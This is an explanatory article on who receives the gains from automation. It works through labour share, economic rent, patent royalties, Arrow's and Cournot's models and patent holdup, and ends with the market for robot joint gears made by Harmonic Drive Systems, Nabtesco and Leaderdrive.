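# Robot ownership, patents and who receives the returns from automation

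## What does it mean to say that robot owners take the gains?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It usually makes the work cheaper. The savings may go to buyers as lower prices, to workers as higher pay, to the investors who financed the machines, or to someone who controls something the machines need, such as a patented part. Economists have disagreed for two centuries about how the savings are divided. The dispute returned to public debate around 2012, when US profits were at a record high and wages were shrinking as a share of national income. It continues today. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US workers' share of business output in early 2026 was the lowest on record.

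A robot is a programmable machine that senses or moves and does physical work. For its statistics, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses a similar international standard, which defines a robot as "a programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. Software that does office work is AI, and automation covers both robots and AI. Automation is only one of five kinds of technological change that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They regard only one kind, the creation of new tasks for people, as unambiguously good for workers.

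### Wages, ordinary returns and rents

The labour share is the part of the value of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. In *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides workers' compensation by the value of output in the same period. If a firm adds $500,000 of value in a year and pays its employees $360,000 in wages and benefits, its labour share is 72%.

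Only part of the other 28% is profit in the economist's sense. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) shows how to split it, using a firm with these figures. The firm has offices worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. At a required rate of 5% a year, the offices cost $44,000 to use. Laptops lose value much faster, so their required rate is 41%, and they cost $28,700. The total, $72,700, is the ordinary return, which is just enough to make someone finance the offices and laptops and covers wear, interest and risk. Barkai calculates each rate by adding the yearly loss of value to the return that lenders and shareholders demand, subtracting any expected rise in the asset's price, and correcting for tax. After wages and the ordinary return, the firm has $67,300 left as pure profit, about 13% of the value added.

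If the ordinary return's share grows at labour's expense, firms are probably replacing workers with equipment. Barkai interprets growth in pure profit's share as a sign of more market power and less competition. But pure profit is whatever is left after the other shares are subtracted, so it will be overstated if statisticians overlook any capital, such as a product design.

Economic rent is income above the amount needed to get someone to supply the labor or property that earns it. David Henderson, in the online encyclopedia Econlib, gives the example of an employee who earns $150,000 and would stay in the job for anything over $130,000. The $20,000 difference is rent, so workers can earn rents as well as owners. Rent-seeking means spending effort to gain or protect a rent, for example by lobbying, without adding to output. Gordon Tullock described it in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in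 1974. Tullock was concerned about waste. A steel company that spends $1 million lobbying for import limits uses up real resources to move money from other people to itself. Henderson's employee receives a rent without rent-seeking in this sense.

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, a patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, holds only in the country or region that granted it, and requires the inventor to disclose how the invention works. The owner may let others use the invention for a fee, called a royalty, and after the patent expires anyone may use the invention freely. WIPO argues that without patents, free-riders would copy inventions and discourage people from making them.

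Patent income is hard to classify. Once an invention exists, a royalty looks like a rent, because the invention would still exist if the payments stopped. But somebody may have paid for the research because they expected royalties. The royalties needed to motivate the research are an ordinary return on it, and only income beyond that is rent.

### Who can receive a $40 saving

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $60 when a robot does it. The $60 already includes the ordinary return on the machine, which is just enough for investors to finance it. The remaining $40 is a gain beyond that return, and someone receives it.

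If many firms can buy the same robot, they will undercut one another until the price has fallen by $40 and buyers have the whole saving. If the remaining workers have bargaining power, such as through a union, some of the saving may go into their pay. A firm that gets the robot before its rivals, or has few rivals, can leave its price unchanged and keep the $40 as pure profit. If the robot needs a patented part, the patent's owner can charge up to $40 a task before the firm would do better to return to hand work. The saving can also be split among these groups.

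To see what happens to the labour share, suppose a product needs two such tasks, each costing $100 by hand. A robot takes over one of them for $60, and we assume for simplicity that the whole $60 is a payment for capital.

| Who receives the $40 | Price | Wages | Ordinary return | Pure profit or royalty | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot yet | $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| Buyers | $160 | $100 | $60 | $0 | 62.5% |
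| Remaining workers | $200 | $140 | $60 | $0 | 70% |
| Firm using the robot | $200 | $100 | $60 | $40 | 50% |
| Patent owner | $200 | $100 | $60 | $40 | 50% |

If buyers receive the whole gain, no one earns a rent, but the labour share still falls from 100% to 62.5% because a $60 ordinary return replaces a $100 wage. If $40 goes to pure profit or a royalty instead, the share falls to 50%. A falling labour share alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone is collecting a rent.

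Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, derive a general version of this result. In their model, production requires a range of tasks, some of which machines can do, and capital earns only its rental rate. In the simplest case, where each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people still do, which automation lowers. They also show that automation reduces an industry's labour share no matter how easily one task can substitute for another.

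A lower labour share does not necessarily mean lower pay, because total wages equal value added multiplied by that share. If the share slips from 62% to 58% while value added grows by 10%, total wages rise by about 3%. Cheaper production can raise the demand for tasks that people still do, and new tasks can raise the labour share again. The size of the saving also matters a good deal. If the robot had cost $95 instead of $60, the worker would still have lost $100 of work, but everyone else would have had only $5 to share. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about technologies of this kind, which displace many workers for a modest gain in productivity.

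Amazon offers a real counterpart to the $40. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) relays a New York Times report on internal documents, according to which robots would let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 US employees by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. The Washington Times (2025) reported Amazon's reply that only some people in the company expected cuts of that size. Even if the estimate is right, it gives only the total saving, not how much of it would go to customers, warehouse staff or shareholders.

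### Robots or robber barons

The modern form of the question owes much to a newspaper column, *Robots and robber barons*, in which Krugman (2012) asked why US corporate profits were at a record while the economy was still deeply depressed. The usual account of inequality, in which technology rewards the educated, did not fit well, because the pay gap between college graduates and other workers had changed little since the early 1990s. Instead, income was moving from workers in general to capital. Krugman saw two plausible explanations and thought both might be partly true.

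One was "robots", meaning that technology had taken a turn against labour. Krugman's example was the computer motherboard. Robots had largely taken over making it, so cheap Asian labour was no longer a reason to make it abroad. The idea has a precedent in the work of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers, but withdrew that view two years later in the third edition of *Principles of Political Economy* and wrote that machinery was often very harmful to them. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) retells the episode and gives the modern term for what Ricardo had in mind, "capital-biased technological change", which means change that, other things equal, lowers the demand for labour and raises the demand for capital.

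The other explanation was "robber barons", meaning monopoly power. Krugman took it from Barry Lynn and Phillip Longman of the New America Foundation, who argued that increasingly concentrated businesses were raising prices without sharing the gains with employees. Monopoly power can lower the labour share without any robots. If the maker of the hand-made $200 product can charge $240 because its competitors have gone, the labour share drops from 100% to 83% even though every worker is still in place. Krugman admitted that he did not know how much either explanation accounted for.

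Technology alone did not seem to explain why profits were high while real interest rates were very low. Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), a round-up of the debate by a Brussels think tank, describes a puzzle raised by the economist Nick Rowe. If machines had become so much more valuable, investors should have been competing for funds to build them, and interest rates should have been high. Rowe wondered whether some of the "profits" were really rents on land and natural resources. Krugman doubted that these rents were large enough and proposed monopoly power instead. A firm with market power earns a lot on its existing capacity but hesitates to build more, because extra output would lower the price of everything it already sells. Profits can then be high while low returns on new investment keep demand for loans low. Monopoly could therefore explain both high profits and low interest rates,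 but the argument does not establish that it did.

### Freeman's answer: it depends who owns them

In *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, Freeman (2014) shifted attention from the technology to its owners. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, wrote the article for IZA World of Labor and uses "robot" to mean computers and AI programs as well as physical machines. His argument rests on a thought experiment in which a machine can replace you at work and earn what you now earn. If you own it, you keep your income and gain free time. If somebody else owns the same machine, you must look for other work at lower pay, and the owner collects your former earnings.

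Freeman later added three "laws" to the thesis, in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The fullest version is in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (Freeman, 2018).

The first law is that robots become better substitutes for people over time, which means that the elasticity of substitution rises. This elasticity measures how easily machines can replace workers when their relative cost changes. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the cost of robots relative to wages raises the amount of robot work relative to human work by about 2%. The higher the elasticity, the more jobs a given fall in robot prices will affect.

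The second law is that technology keeps lowering the cost of these substitutes, which drives down wages wherever robots and people compete. Freeman cites estimates by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels that robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about four-fifths after adjusting for better quality.

The third law, as Freeman worded it in 2018, is that the effect on incomes depends on who owns the technology. In Harvard Magazine two years earlier, he had worded it as a forecast that income would come increasingly from owning robots and other capital and less from work. The 2018 wording is conditional, which makes it easier to defend.

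This argument doesn't imply mass unemployment. Freeman accepts the principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the work where machines outperform them least. If a robot is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50% better at picking blueberries, the robot drives and the person picks blueberries. However, the principle doesn't guarantee that picking blueberries will pay well.

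Herbert Simon made an argument in 1965 that is more optimistic for workers. He reasoned that the gains from technology go to whatever is hardest to supply more of. Investors can always finance more machines at roughly the going return, but the number of workers grows slowly, so in the long run competition among owners of capital means that workers receive the gains as higher wages. Freeman grants that this fits the historical record, since the real return on capital has been roughly constant over the long run while real wages have risen. The objection is that Simon treated all workers as alike and ignored who owned the machines. A machine that can do everything a worker does also amounts to an extra worker, so labour would no longer be scarce.

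Freeman's thought experiment assumes that the replacement robot goes on earning the worker's old pay of $100, although it costs only $60. If anyone can buy such a robot, competition will bring its earnings down to $60, and its owner will get only an ordinary return. The displaced worker is still worse off, but the $40 goes to the people who buy what the robot produces. Falling robot prices, which Freeman's second law predicts, make this more likely. Ownership by itself brings in the ordinary return, which can be a large sum if there are many robots. An owner needs some protection from competitors to keep the $40 as well.

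### Three claims in one

To say that a rent-seeking capital class takes the gains from automation is to make three claims together, and they call for different evidence.

One meaning of the claim that robot owners take the gains is that owners of capital gain at labour's expense. This is a claim about the labour share, wages and the return on capital, and it could be true even in a fully competitive economy. Freeman's thesis depends on little more than this and unequal ownership. Freeman's preferred remedy, wider employee ownership, would spread ordinary returns on capital as readily as rents, which are returns above the competitive level.

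The claim that robot owners take the gains can also mean that the gain is a rent. Evidence for this would have to come from pure profits, prices and royalties, because the labour share falls whether or not there is a rent. Dean Baker, writing for the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR, 2020), takes this view furthest. He argues that without patents and copyrights robots would be as cheap as washing machines.

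The last is that a distinct class seeks and receives the rent. Krugman (2026) comes close to this in *The New Inequality*, where he describes a small group that lives overwhelmingly from its assets and takes a growing part of the economy's rewards. But rent can also go to pension funds, and so to people who work for a living, or to skilled employees as higher pay. Even if the recipients are few and rich, they may only have bought shares in a company that earns the rent. Calling them rent-seekers requires evidence that they acted to gain or protect the income, such as by lobbying for longer patents or for rules that keep competitors out.

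## How can a patent on one part of a robot produce income for its owner?

In *How intellectual property rules help the rich and hurt the poor*, Dean Baker (2016) compares robots to washing machines in what they would cost to make. He reasons that robots probably need no rare materials and that other robots could do most of the work to build them, so a household robot might sell for a few hundred dollars at the local hardware store. If robots stay expensive, he would look for the reason in patents and related protections.

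Baker's 2020 article for CEPR answers the common worry that income will pass from workers to the owners of robots. Baker argues that owning a robot is a legal relationship, not a technical one, so the value of owning one depends on the law. The article supports this with a thought experiment in which Congress abolishes every patent and copyright but all existing technology remains. Competitors would copy drugs, medical equipment, phones and computers, and prices would drop close to the cost of production, so pay in most jobs would buy more. Demand for engineers and scientists would collapse, because companies would have little reason to fund research that anyone could copy. Incomes would become much more equal although the machines were the same, so Baker concludes that inequality comes from the rules on technology.

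The sums may be large. Baker (2018), in *Is Intellectual Property the Root of All Evil?*, estimates that Americans pay close to $1 trillion a year more for protected products than they would in a free market, which is more than 60% of after-tax corporate profits. Baker's 2018 talk of the same title lists items that total $827 billion, including $315.5 billion for prescription drugs, but robots are not listed separately. For computers, communications equipment and non-medical instruments, the estimated saving from a free market is 60% of spending in each case, which looks like a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. The estimate is therefore poor evidence about robots. Other research offers little help. *Intellectual Property Rights and Inequality* describes the role of such protection in inequality as "almost completely unstudied, at least by economists".

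Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, also treats patents as only part of the explanation. Baker lists longer and stronger patents among several policies that send income upward, along with bankruptcy laws that favour private equity, and calls unions the most important of the institutions that once spread productivity gains widely.

### How high the royalty can go

In the earlier example, a task costs $100 by hand and $60 by robot. If the robot cannot work without a patented gripper, and hand work is the only alternative, the patent's owner can charge a royalty of up to $40 a task. At the full $40, the price of the task stays at about $100 and buyers gain nothing from the robot.

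Now another company brings out a slower gripper that does not infringe the patent, and a task done with it costs $80. No firm will pay more than $80 per task, including the royalty, to use the patented robot, so the royalty falls to $20. If the firms that use robots compete with one another, they pass the $20 saving on to their customers. The slower gripper has this effect even if nobody buys one.

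When the patent expires, anyone may make the original gripper. The royalty disappears and competition brings the price of the task down to $60.

| Best alternative to the patented robot | Most a firm will pay per task | Royalty | Saving that reaches buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand work at $100 | $100 | $40 | $0 |
| Rival robot at $80 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Copies of the same robot at $60, after expiry | $60 | $0 | $40 |

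The royalty therefore depends on how much better the patented robot is than the next-best way of doing the job, and not on the cost of inventing or making the gripper. This supports Baker's point that a cheap object can bring in a large income. The argument could fail if a close substitute exists, because the patent would then bring in very little.

Instead of charging royalties, patent owners can make the part themselves and sell it at a high price. Shapiro (2001) points out in *Navigating the Patent Thicket* that the theory is the same either way. If a robot does 1,000 tasks in its working life, a royalty of $40 a task is worth the same to the patent owner, interest aside, as an extra $40,000 on the price of the gripper. Patent income can therefore appear in the accounts as a parts manufacturer's profit, and published royalties may understate it.

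### When the owner chooses to cut the price

So far the number of tasks has been fixed. In practice, buyers want more of something when it gets cheaper, so a patent owner may prefer to charge less. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out when this happens for an inventor who licenses a cheaper method to an industry of competing firms.

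Suppose that at a price of P dollars buyers want 150 − P tasks a day, so at $100 they buy 50. Firms can always supply the task by hand for $100, so the price can't go higher than that. Without this competition, a seller with the $60 robot would charge $105, halfway between the cost of $60 and the $150 at which nobody buys. The inventor therefore sets the royalty at $40. The price stays at $100, and the inventor receives the whole benefit of the invention, an income of 50 × $40 = $2,000 a day.

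If the robot instead does the task for $20, the inventor could charge a royalty of $80, keep the price at $100 and earn 50 × $80 = $4,000. But a royalty of $65 would earn more, because it lowers the price to $85, at which buyers want 65 tasks, and 65 × $65 = $4,225. Buyers then save $15 a task while the patent is still in force. Arrow called such cost reductions drastic. In this example, a reduction is drastic if it brings the robot's cost below $50 a task.

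Let c be the cost of a task with the old method, c′ the cost with the new one, and p′ the price that a monopolist with the new method would charge. The patent owner's best royalty is c − c′ if p′ is above c, and p′ − c′ if p′ is below c.

In both cases the old method remains available, so the patent owner can take all of the gain from the invention but cannot leave buyers worse off than before. Displaced workers have no such protection, and Arrow's calculation does not cover them.

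Arrow also asked whether a firm that already has a monopoly has more reason to invent. With the same demand and hand work costing $100 a task, a monopolist charges $125, sells 25 tasks a day and earns $625. With the robot, which costs $60 a task, it charges $105, sells 45 tasks and earns $2,025. The robot adds only $1,400 a day, against the $2,000 that an outside inventor can collect from competing firms. The monopolist has less incentive to invent because it already earns a profit without the robot. Arrow acknowledged, however, that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention for itself. A patent on an invention and a monopoly over the final product thus have different effects: both produce income above cost, but only the patent ties that income to having invented something.

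### Several patents on one robot

A robot may need a gripper, a camera, a motor drive and control software, and a different company may hold the patent on each. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of situation in 1838 (reprinted in English as Cournot, 2008). His example was brass, which is made from copper and zinc, and he supposed that one monopolist controlled the copper and another the zinc.

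Suppose that robots cost nothing to make and that buyers want 100 − P of them at a price of P. If one company owns all the patents, its most profitable price is 50. At that price, it sells 50 robots and earns 2,500.

If the patents are instead split between a gripper company and a camera company, and each starts by charging 25, the robot still costs 50 and each company earns 1,250. If the gripper company then raises its fee to 37.5, the robot costs 62.5 and sales drop to 37.5. The gripper company's income rises to 1,406, while the camera company's falls to 938. The gripper company has no reason to take that loss into account, and the camera company has the same incentive to raise its own fee. The two stop changing their fees only when each charges 33.3 and the robot costs 66.7. Together they then earn 2,222, which is less than one owner would have earned.

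| Separate owners | Fee of each | Price of the robot | Robots sold | Owners' joint income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |

Buyers' gain here is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. With four owners the robot costs 80, and both the owners and the buyers do worse than under a single monopoly.

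Shapiro proves more generally that if N owners each hold an essential patent and set their fees independently, the margin over cost, as a share of the price, is N/ε. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A monopolist's margin would be 1/ε. The price is not N times as high, because buyers usually become more sensitive to price as it rises. In the example, ε is 1 at a price of 50, 2 at 66.7 and 4 at 80.

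Cournot noticed that when monopolists of copper and zinc join forces, the price of brass falls and everyone gains, whereas buyers lose when rivals selling the same thing join forces. Patent owners can get the same result as the copper and zinc monopolists through a cross-licence, in which two companies let each other use their patents, or through a patent pool, which licenses many patents as a package. Shapiro's example of a pool is the Manufacturers Aircraft Association of 1917, which brought together aeroplane patents controlled by Wright-Martin, Curtiss and others. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had to press the industry to form it.

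The argument holds only if the robot needs every patent. If a robot could use either of two patented grippers, the patent owners compete, and a pool would end that competition. Cournot's calculation also assumes that each owner sets its fee independently. Owners who negotiate with a robot maker could agree on a lower total, because all of them would gain.

This partly supports Baker's argument, because patents divided among several owners can make robots even more expensive than a single patent would. But the owners' combined income falls as the price rises, so an expensive robot is not by itself evidence of a large rent.

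### What limits the income and what prolongs it

Competitors can invent around a patent, as the maker of the $80 robot did. How well this works depends on timing. Suppose a royalty-free alternative to the patented gripper would add only $1 to the cost of a task. A robot maker that knows about the patent in time will pay a royalty of $1 at most. But the patent office may grant the patent after the robot has gone into mass production. If redesigning the robot at that point would add another $15 a task, the owner can demand up to $16 for an invention worth $1. Shapiro called this hold-up and considered it worst in industries such as semiconductors, where one product can infringe hundreds of patents.

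Courts can make hold-up worse by granting injunctions. A patent owner who wins a lawsuit may obtain an order to stop sales of the whole product, even if the patent covers only one feature. Lemley and Shapiro (2006), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, use bargaining theory to show that the threat of an injunction pushes royalties above a benchmark based on the value of the technology and the strength of the patent. The excess is hard to defend as a reward for inventing, because it comes from the cost of changing a finished product.

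A court can also invalidate a patent, for instance because the invention was not new. This helps every company that wants to use the invention, including the challenger's rivals, so the challenger pays the legal costs but gets only part of the benefit. The challenger may do better to settle in return for a cheap licence or a payment. Shapiro warns that such settlements can leave consumers and later entrants worse off.

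Powerful customers also limit the income. If only one warehouse company could buy the gripper, it can refuse to pay more than, say, $10 a task and keep the other $30. Baharad and Parchomovsky (2025) argue in *Patent Monopsonies* that in some industries consumers pay high prices because of such dominant buyers, known as monopsonies, rather than because of patents. If so, forcing the patent owner to license more cheaply would reduce innovation without helping consumers.

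Expiry is the firmest limit on a patent's income. The 20 years run from the filing date, so development and patent office delays after that date shorten the period in which the owner can earn income. Companies often try to extend this period by patenting improvements, but a new patent does not revive the old one. If an improved gripper lowers the cost of a task from $60 to $55, its owner can charge only $5 for the improvement once the original is free to copy. The owner can charge more if customers cannot practically return to the old model, for example because new robots do not accept it.

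A company can earn the $40 without a patent by keeping a manufacturing method or control software secret. Secrecy has no expiry date, but competitors may work the method out. Arrow noted that using information in production tends to reveal at least part of it, and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Secrecy also complicates Baker's thought experiment. If Congress abolished patents, some companies would hide what they now publish, and prices might not fall all the way to $60.

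The patent owner can also buy off competitors. If firms do a million tasks a year in the $80 example, the slower gripper costs the owner $20 million a year in lost royalties, even though its maker may sell nothing. The owner can therefore offer that maker far more than it could hope to earn by competing. Shapiro describes patent disputes that ended in a merger, and others in which one side paid the other to stay out of the market. In one case that US authorities were investigating in 2000, the drug company Abbott had reportedly agreed to pay the generic manufacturer Geneva $4.5 million a month to delay a copy of a blood pressure drug. Abbott said the agreement was lawful. Developing a better gripper may also prolong the owner's income, but buying off a competitor is rent-seeking because it does so without improving the technology.

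### Reward or rent?

One objection to calling any of this income a rent is that it pays for invention. Arrow's account of information supports this objection, because without legal protection the first customer could reproduce the invention and undersell the inventor.

Charging for a patent also reduces use of the invention. In the example with demand of 150 − P, buyers want 90 tasks a day at $60 but only 50 at the patented price of $100. The other 40 tasks are not done, although buyers value each of them at more than it would cost. Arrow concluded that private invention leads to such under-use precisely to the extent that inventors succeed in charging for the information. Arrow also expected private firms to do too little research, because it is risky and inventors can capture only some of its value. On this view, patents can make existing inventions too expensive and still lead to too few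 new ones.

Baker accepts that research has to be funded somehow. The thought experiment in the CEPR article keeps today's inventions and allows the demand for new research to collapse, so it is a much stronger argument about existing robots than about robots nobody has developed yet. Baker replies that there is little evidence that longer and stronger protection has sped up innovation, and prefers more public funding. Baker (2026) argues in *The Masses Against the Oligarchs* that software billionaires such as Bill Gates and Larry Ellison would have far less money with shorter patents and copyrights and more public research. Even if that is right, Baker's trillion-dollar estimate does not measure rent, because Baker does not subtract the cost of the research that the higher prices pay for.

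In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz define "innovator rents" more carefully, as what innovators earn above the cost of innovating. Whether such rents exist depends on who else could have competed. If only a few people have the necessary skill, they can earn more than their costs. The first company to succeed can also earn rents if others stay out because they expect it to cut its price when they enter, leaving them unable to recover their research spending. If many equally able innovators can enter, they keep entering until the expected rent is zero.

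A few entrants can make enormous fortunes even when the expected rent is zero, because most entrants lose money. Looking only at the winners therefore exaggerates the rent. Korinek and Stiglitz think the rewards in new technologies have become more lopsided.

A $40 royalty on each of a million tasks a year brings the owner of the gripper patent $40 million a year. If 12 years of patent life remain when the gripper goes on sale and investors want 10% a year, the royalties are worth about $273 million at launch. If research up to then cost $30 million, including interest, the owner appears to have made nine times the outlay. But if only one such project in four succeeds, investors need $120 million from each success to break even on average, and the rent is $153 million. If only one in ten succeeds, they need $300 million, and the royalties are too small to justify the research.

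Separating reward from rent therefore requires knowing how much the owner itself spent, how many similar projects failed, and how likely success looked at the start. It also requires separating the patent's contribution from income that comes from good manufacturing or a trusted brand. The hardest thing to know is whether the inventor would have gone ahead for less. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that if Gates had known in advance that the government would take half of everything above $10 billion, it would hardly have affected innovation or investment. That is plausible, but a judgement about one very rich founder is weak evidence about an ordinary robotics company.

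The calculation also involves more than the inventor's costs. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that some of an innovator's return may be profit that would otherwise have gone to another entrepreneur. If a competitor would have patented much the same gripper a year later, society gained the use of it only one year sooner, but the patent's owner may collect royalties for all 12 years.

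## Who controls the key parts of robots today, and how?

The closest real equivalent to the imaginary patented gripper in the earlier examples is the precision gear inside each of a robot's joints. An electric motor spins thousands of times a minute with little force. The gear converts this into the slow, forceful motion that a robot's elbow needs, and lets the elbow stop in exactly the right place. Few companies make it well.

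In *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), the consultancy Roland Berger projects that the parts of an advanced humanoid, a robot built roughly like a person, will cost about $11,000 in 2035. Actuators, which combine a motor, gear and electronics to move the body, would account for $4,000 of this, and the hands for another $1,400.

### Strain wave gears

Light joints, such as wrists, often contain a strain wave gear. A thin, flexible ring with, say, 100 teeth on its outside sits within a rigid ring with 102 teeth on its inside. The motor turns an oval piece that bends the thin ring, so that the teeth mesh only at the two ends of the oval. Each time the oval goes round, the thin ring moves back by two teeth. The motor therefore turns 50 times for each turn of the joint. The teeth have almost no play between them, which makes the joint accurate.

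The American inventor Clarence Walton Musser devised the gear in 1955. His US patent was granted in 1959 and expired in 1976, because US patents then lasted 17 years from grant. Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese company, was founded in 1970 to make the gear with American technology. Its executive Yoshihide Kiyosawa says in an undated interview on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA (*Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*), that business was at a standstill in the 1970s. It picked up from about 1978, roughly two years after the patent expired, when makers of industrial robots began to replace hydraulic motors with electric ones.

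The company prospered anyway. Finboard's investor data page *Harmonic Drive Systems Inc* lists its operating profit (profit before interest and tax) as 27.2% of sales in the year to March 2015. In the year to March 2019, the company reported an operating profit of ¥16.9 billion on sales of ¥67.8 billion, or 25%. Later patents may have contributed. For example, the company introduced a new tooth shape in 1988, but any patents filed before then would have expired by about 2008.

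Harmonic Drive Systems calls the design, production and assembly skills it has built up over more than 50 years its greatest strength (annual report, *有価証券報告書*, 2026). According to the JAXA interview, workers at its main Japanese plant made most of the 40,000 gears a month by hand, measuring each one and machining it again until it was precise enough.

The history of Leaderdrive, the main Chinese challenger, supports the explanation, even though companies like to credit their own skill. Anyone could lawfully copy Musser's gear after 1976. Leaderdrive's founder, Zuo Yuyu, started working on such gears in 2003 and set up the company in 2011. Humanoid Guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares* reports that Zuo said Japanese firms dominated the key technologies and that progress came through "constant trial and error". In 2018, according to a Shanghai Stock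 Exchange profile, Leaderdrive began a workshop for 500,000 gears a year, about as many as the Japanese plant made.

Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Leaderdrive had about 15% of the world market for strain wave gears and ranked second. J.P. Morgan puts Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market at 30% to 40%. Such figures are rough, and company news of this kind is aimed at investors. Harmonic Drive Systems now describes its own world share only as high.

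Harmonic Drive Systems' profits have shrunk far more than its sales. By Finboard's figures, the company made ¥29.5 billion in operating profit in the two years to March 2019, but only ¥22.6 billion in the next seven years combined. Its margin was about 4% in the year to March 2026. The margin recovered to 11% in April to June 2026, according to the company's quarterly results, *2027年３月期 第１四半期決算短信* (2026).

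A slump in demand for robots caused only part of the fall. Operating profit was 80% lower in the year to March 2026 than in the year to March 2018, even though sales were 10% higher. Chinese competition may have pushed prices down, and the company may have built more capacity than it could fill.

Part of Harmonic Drive Systems' 25% margin in 2019 was an ordinary return on its assets, which were ¥138 billion that March. If investors wanted 8% a year before tax, that return was about ¥11 billion, leaving nearly ¥6 billion of pure profit. In the year to March 2026 the company earned 2.3% on assets of ¥111 billion, less than any plausible ordinary return. These figures may understate the return on gear-making, because the assets include businesses the company bought, such as its German affiliate. Even so, the best-known supplier of a key robot part seems to have lost its pure profit within a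 few years while keeping its leading position.

Leaderdrive, the follower, is now more profitable than Harmonic Drive Systems, the pioneer. Leaderdrive's net profit, after interest and tax, was 20% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or 17% without one-off items, according to Gasgoo. Harmonic Drive Systems' net profit was 8% of revenue in April to June.

### Cycloidal gears

The base and shoulder of a large robot usually have a cycloidal gear, which can take heavy loads and shocks. The industry often calls it an RV gear. Ordinary gearwheels first reduce the motor's speed and turn off-centre shafts, which push a disc with a wavy edge around the inside of a ring of pins. If the disc has 39 waves and the ring has 40 pins, the disc rotates by only one wave for each turn of the shafts. Many pins share the load at any moment.

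The leading supplier is another Japanese company, Nabtesco. On its website, Nabtesco says that it invented the two-stage version, has a 60% share of the market in industrial robotics and supplies all the major robot makers. Kiyosawa claimed 30% to 40% of the industrial robot market for Harmonic Drive Systems. Together, these shares would leave at most 10% for other suppliers, so the companies probably measured different markets, or measured at different times.

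Nabtesco has worked in robotics for more than 40 years, according to its exhibitor page for the "all about automation" trade fair. Patents from its first years in the field would have expired by about 2006. The company may hold newer patents on improvements.

Nabtesco's profit margins are modest for a company with such a large market share. In the first half of 2026, the division that makes its robot gears had an operating profit of ¥4.8 billion, before some head-office costs, on sales of ¥45.5 billion, according to the company's half-year report, *半期報告書* (2026). That is a margin of 10.6%, up from 5.0% a year earlier. One likely reason margins are modest is that Nabtesco sells to large robot makers that can bargain hard, like the dominant buyer of grippers in the earlier example. One of these robot makers, FANUC, also owns 3.2% of Nabtesco's shares, so it receives a small part of Nabtesco's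 profits.

Chinese competition also limits the price. The research firm TrendForce found in *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* (2024) that Chinese makers of RV gears were rising quickly and replacing imports in China, while Japanese companies still had most of the market for strain wave gears.

Gear makers' sales and profit margins give a rough estimate of how much they could add to the price of a robot. According to *Market Outlook for Precision Gearboxes and Geared Motors* (2026), by Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis, sales of precision gears for industrial robots came to $790 million in 2024, when factories built about 502,000 of these robots. That is nearly $1,600 of gears per robot. The gear makers' operating profit would be about $170 per robot at Nabtesco's recent margin, or about $390 at the 25% margin that Harmonic Drive Systems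 earned in 2019.

An industrial robot usually sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its price would hardly change if the gear makers gave up all their profit. Baker may still be right that robots could be much cheaper, but most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere.

Humanoids have more joints, so they need more gears. By Mou's figures, gear makers earned $16 million from humanoids in 2024 and about five times as much in 2025, when production passed 10,000. The 2025 revenue works out to roughly $8,000 per robot, twice what Roland Berger projects for all the body actuators of an advanced humanoid in 2035, motors included. The consultancy estimates that actuators and other critical systems must become 50% to 90% cheaper before humanoids can sell widely. Gear makers can therefore expect many more orders, but also strong pressure to cut prices.

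### Motors, screws, sensors and controllers

A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, most with their own motor. Several large electrical companies, including Yaskawa and Panasonic, make suitable motors, and the basic designs are old. Control over the magnets in these motors is tighter. The strongest compact motors need rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Its control comes from its mines, processing plants and scale, and its government can also withhold export licences.

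Some humanoid limbs use a planetary roller screw, which turns the spin of a motor into a straight push. Threaded rollers surround a threaded shaft, and the manufacturer has to grind them accurately so that they share the load. Leaderdrive has added these screws to its range. A company that has learned to make one precise part can evidently move into another, which makes it harder for any single supplier to keep earning rents.

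Cameras are a mature product, and robot makers can buy the same kinds that phone and car makers use. Touch sensing is harder. Roland Berger estimates that a robotic hand needs more than 100 sensors to feel as well as a human one, and that today's advanced hands last less than a year in volume use. Whoever solves these problems will probably hold patents with many years left to run, so unexpired patents are more likely to matter for hands than for gears.

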